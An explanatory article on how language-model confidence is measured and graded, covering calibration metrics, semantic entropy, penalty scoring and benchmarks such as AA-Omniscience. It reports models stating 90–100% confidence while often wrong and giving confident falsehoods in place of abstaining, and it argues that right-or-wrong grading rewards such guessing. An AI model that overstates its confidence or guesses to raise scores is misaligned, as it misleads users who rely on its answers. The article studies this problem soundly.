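A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

A single answer can't show this, because it is either right or wrong. Testers sort many answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

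ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Here are invented results for 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points. Average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 65%, a difference of only 11 points, because the model was underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, so the errors partly cancel in the averages.

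A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the table had given 65%, its overall accuracy, as its confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Constant confidence gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's AUROC is 0.55, so its confidence hardly separates the two.

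The Brier score combines the two. Its simplest version is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The version used in forecasting test scores adds up the squares for every option. On average, a model gets its lowest Brier score by reporting the chance it really assigns to being right. The model in the table scores 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.23 it would get by reporting 65% confidence every time.

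### Four ways to get a confidence

In the invented Canberra example, greedy decoding produces "Sydney", and the confidence in that answer depends on where the tester looks for it.

The model assigns Sydney 49% of the total probability it gives to the listed options. This method takes little compute, but its result depends on which wrong options are listed. When Hobart replaces Sydney on the list, the same model picks Canberra with 79% confidence.

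The probability of the written answer is 35%. It doesn't depend on any list of answer options, but it depends on wording, since a model that might write either "Sydney" or "It's Sydney" divides its probability between the two.

A tester can estimate a model's confidence without access to its probabilities by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appears. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, which a single answer would not have revealed.

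The last method is to ask the model how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot and takes one reply. But the number is generated text, and it may have little to do with the model's internal probabilities, as Song and colleagues found with answers about grammar.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses both option probabilities and stated confidence to predict when a model will decline to answer. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions without being allowed to abstain, so the option of declining could not affect their confidence. The study used confidence from this phase to predict abstention in later phases, after correcting the option probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single constant chosen to make confidence fit accuracy as well as possible.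 This correction does not change the top option on any question. The main analysis left stated confidence uncorrected. If confidence predicts abstention, it is connected to what the model does, which a low calibration error alone would not show.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Early results used the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options as a measure of its confidence. In the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy. When the prompt included no solved examples, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and the two differed by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

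*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options in a clear format, and that calibration improved with model size. Replacing an option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration, so the result depended on the form of the question.

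They also had models judge their own written answers. They showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "True". The judgments improved when the prompt also included other answers the model had sampled, presumably because the model could compare them. Gekhman and colleagues later used the probability of "True" to look for hidden knowledge.

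In OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), the base model had an expected calibration error of 0.007 on part of MMLU. After further training, which included reinforcement learning, the error was 0.074. Kalai and colleagues explain that a base model should start out calibrated because, if it gave a group of statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce its loss, so training tends to remove such errors. Reinforcement learning rewards the answer a model gives, and the reward can be the same whether the model gave that answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. The resulting miscalibration may be partly superficial, since Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment corrected much of it in their own models after reinforcement learning.

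### Stated confidence in current models

Companies often hide token probabilities, so recent tests mostly ask models to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 private four-option questions and give their confidence in each answer. Some questions needed spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone flips a mug with a hole in it. Others needed precise arithmetic or an exact word from a well-known book. A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

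Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, much worse than the 0.25 that a confidence of 50% on every question always scores. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard and 0.121 with high, so more reasoning helped only up to a point.

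ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with a confidence of 25%, which scores 0.1875. This comparison is harsher than it sounds. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time, and gives 60% for every answer, scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, also worse than the random guesser. The guesser does well because an answer that is probably wrong is easy to predict. A score between 0.1875 and 0.25 is therefore compatible with good calibration, though not with much ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

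On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave their confidence as 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right far more often than that. The volunteer got 28% right. The models may have had some idea of what kiosks in Madrid look like, or the options may have contained clues. A question that nobody can answer in an open format may be partly guessable from a list of options, so multiple choice is a poor way to test whether a model recognises its ignorance.

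When a model refused to answer, the benchmark recorded a random answer with 25% confidence, so some of the confidence scores didn't come from the models. Most of the refusals on the exact-word questions were about copyright. Scoring refusals this way is fairer than leaving them out, but a refusal to quote a novel doesn't show whether the model remembers the word.

Other tests found much more overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six developers as they answered questions as agents. The models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers, which gave users almost no help in choosing which ones to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

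A model's probabilities can be too high and still rank questions in a useful order. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and give a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model tried the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, so when a conjecture the model settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. This is fairly impressive, because the model had already left out the conjectures it considered hopeless, which would have been the easiest to rank. But the AUROC would be the same if every probability were twice as high as it should have been. A mathematician could use the probabilities to decide which conjecture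 to try first, but would need to check separately whether they were too high before betting on one.

### One meaning in many wordings

A low probability for a written answer does not always indicate uncertainty. The model may divide its probability among many wordings of the same answer, as with "Whirlpool bath" and "Bathtub", or among several right answers. After "A river in France is the", for example, a model could give the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône 30% each. None of these probabilities is high, but correct answers receive 90% in total.

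Semantic entropy deals with the first problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, sampling each answer independently.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. A second model judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question, and answers that imply each other go into the same group.
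3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's probabilities aren't available, count the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), over the groups *g*.

Suppose ten sampled answers consist of "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. If each wording counts as a different answer, the entropy is 1.57 bits, which suggests considerable doubt. But all three wordings mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is zero. If four of the answers were instead Canberra, three Sydney and three Melbourne, both entropies would be 1.57 bits, reflecting real doubt about which city is the capital.

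Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for having the model judge its own answer. Grouping answers by meaning helps, but in about a fifth of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one was rated at least as trustworthy.

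The method can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it always gave 2 or 3, though the right number is 1. Answers that fall into two groups have at most 1 bit of entropy, and if the model had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero. The birthday question suits the method much better, because a model with no information about a date is unlikely to give the same one every time.

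Semantic entropy can also mistake a variety of correct answers for ignorance. A model asked to name a French river may answer "the Loire" once and "the Seine" the next time, and it will look uncertain because the answers have different meanings. The method also separates compatible answers that differ in precision. "1427" implies "the 15th century", but the reverse isn't true, so the two go in different groups. The tester also has to generate several answers and compare them. This is often worthwhile for a question with one short answer, but the method is harder to apply to a page of text, which may contain dozens of claims, each with its own chance of being wrong.

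### When guessing pays

These methods try to detect uncertainty from outside. A simpler approach would be to let the model say that it doesn't know, but most tests don't reward this. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions scores 60% if it leaves the rest blank. If it guesses blindly on the rest, it scores about 70%, and its 30 or so wrong answers look the same as its right ones. Correcting for guessing brings the score back to about 60% but doesn't show which answers were guesses.

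The penalty for wrong answers that Balepur and colleagues propose changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points, a model with a chance *p* of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)c

points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than c / (1 + c). The last column shows what an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth.

| Penalty *c* | Answer only if the chance is above | Expected points at 60% |
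|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 |
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.47 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

A penalty of one third of a point per wrong answer only cancels the expected gain from blind guessing among four options. The penalty has to be larger to discourage answers that are only slightly more likely than chance to be right.

A model can follow such a rule only if it estimates *p* well. The invented model in the first table was right on 70% of the answers in which it had 90% confidence. With a penalty of 3, it would give all those answers and lose an average of 0.2 points on each. A test with penalties therefore measures knowledge and calibration together, and a low score might come from a lack of either.

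Multiple-choice tests can also let a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, includes this option in a version it runs of the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects.

### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argue that ordinary grading is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of a model's training.

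A base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by accepting every statement whose probability is above a cut-off. Imagine a test with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. If the model sorts a share *m* of them wrongly, it must also write errors at a rate of at least about

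2m − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The fraction in the middle is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and should be small after base training. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low ECE because δ compares probabilities at a single cut-off.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it never read. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong.

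This doesn't make errors inevitable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would make none. In the formula, such a program has a large δ because it doesn't imitate the way people write. Further training could therefore teach a model to abstain, and the second part of the argument is about why it often doesn't.

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. Training a model to do well on these tests therefore teaches it to guess when it doesn't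 know the answer.

The problem comes more from the grading than from the multiple-choice format. Several of the nine benchmarks require written solutions or working code, and their grading rewards guessing in the same way. A lucky guess is less likely without answer options, but a guess still can't lower the score.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a line to the instructions of existing tests, telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. This is the formula for *c*, rearranged. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Most earlier tests with penalties left the threshold out of the instructions, so they gave the model no indication of how cautious to be. By stating several thresholds, a tester can check whether the model becomes more selective as the penalty rises.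 The model does not have to state a probability, and differently worded answers make marking no harder than usual.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in *The Conversation* in 2025 that people would abandon a chatbot that often admitted it didn't know, and that estimating confidence takes extra computing power. This gives companies a good reason to resist, but it applies less to the proposal itself, since the stated threshold can be zero for someone who wants the best guess and 90% for someone checking a dose.

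A bigger weakness is that the second part of the argument rests on incentives. Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy maximizes a model's score, and they show that most tests reward that strategy. They don't train two models under different grading rules and compare them, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since a person who isn't sure can give a vaguer answer or respond with a question.

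### A test that lets models decline

Artificial Analysis has built a similar test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer in their own words, without tools. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

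A second model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. With *r* right answers, *p* partially correct ones, *w* wrong ones and *a* abstentions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (r − w) / (r + p + w + a)

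hallucination rate = w / (p + w + a)

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 at high effort got 39% right but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and had the best net score, 4.8.

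In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, having revised or removed ambiguous and saturated questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that net scores fell by an average of 2 points, so results from the two versions are roughly comparable. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's methodology page. Here are four leading models from autumn 2026. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

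| Model and effort | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The Opus and Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, and the Fable 5.2 figures come from its live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra's rate had been 50%. That model was already a large improvement on its predecessor, with a rate of 51% compared with 92% on the older version of the test (Artificial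 Analysis, 2026).

Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to about 12% of all questions, although its "hallucination rate" is 57%. The name is easy to misread, because the rate is not the percentage of the model's answers that are false. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 is the highest of any model.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20%. If its successor learns the answers to 30 of the declined questions and is otherwise the same, it gets 80 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 50%. Each model's rate covers only the questions it didn't get right, so the set differs between models. For a model that knows a lot, that set is small and may consist mostly of questions on which it has firm misconceptions. This could explain part of the difference between the rates of Fable 5.2 and Gemini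 4 Argon, but not why Fable 5.2 gives six times as many wrong answers as Argon on the same test.

A high hallucination rate may even result from the best strategy for maximizing the net score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answered them all, it would get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of about 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declined them all, both would be zero. The instructions don't state the penalty for wrong answers, so they give the model no basis for deciding that a 60% chance is high enough to answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, which would supply that information.

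A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either. On the live page, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small can probably answer very little and declines most of the rest. Carbon's rate also depends on its effort setting, rising from 4% at medium to 11% at high. An instruction to abstain presumably matters too, much as the "yo be real" prompt did for GPT-3.

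Models have improved much more at answering correctly than at declining when they can't. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 because models now answer far more questions correctly. But when they don't have the correct answer, some of the best models still give a wrong one more often than they decline. Claude 4.1 Opus's 2025 results imply a hallucination rate of about 49%, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2 a year later.

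Right-or-wrong grading can encourage guessing, but it evidently doesn't force developers to produce models that guess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report many of the same right-or-wrong tests, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis has changed the incentive in its own ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. For a model with 60 right answers and 40 abstentions out of 100, one more right answer adds 0.1 points to the index and a wrong one subtracts 0.125. Answering another question raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 56%.
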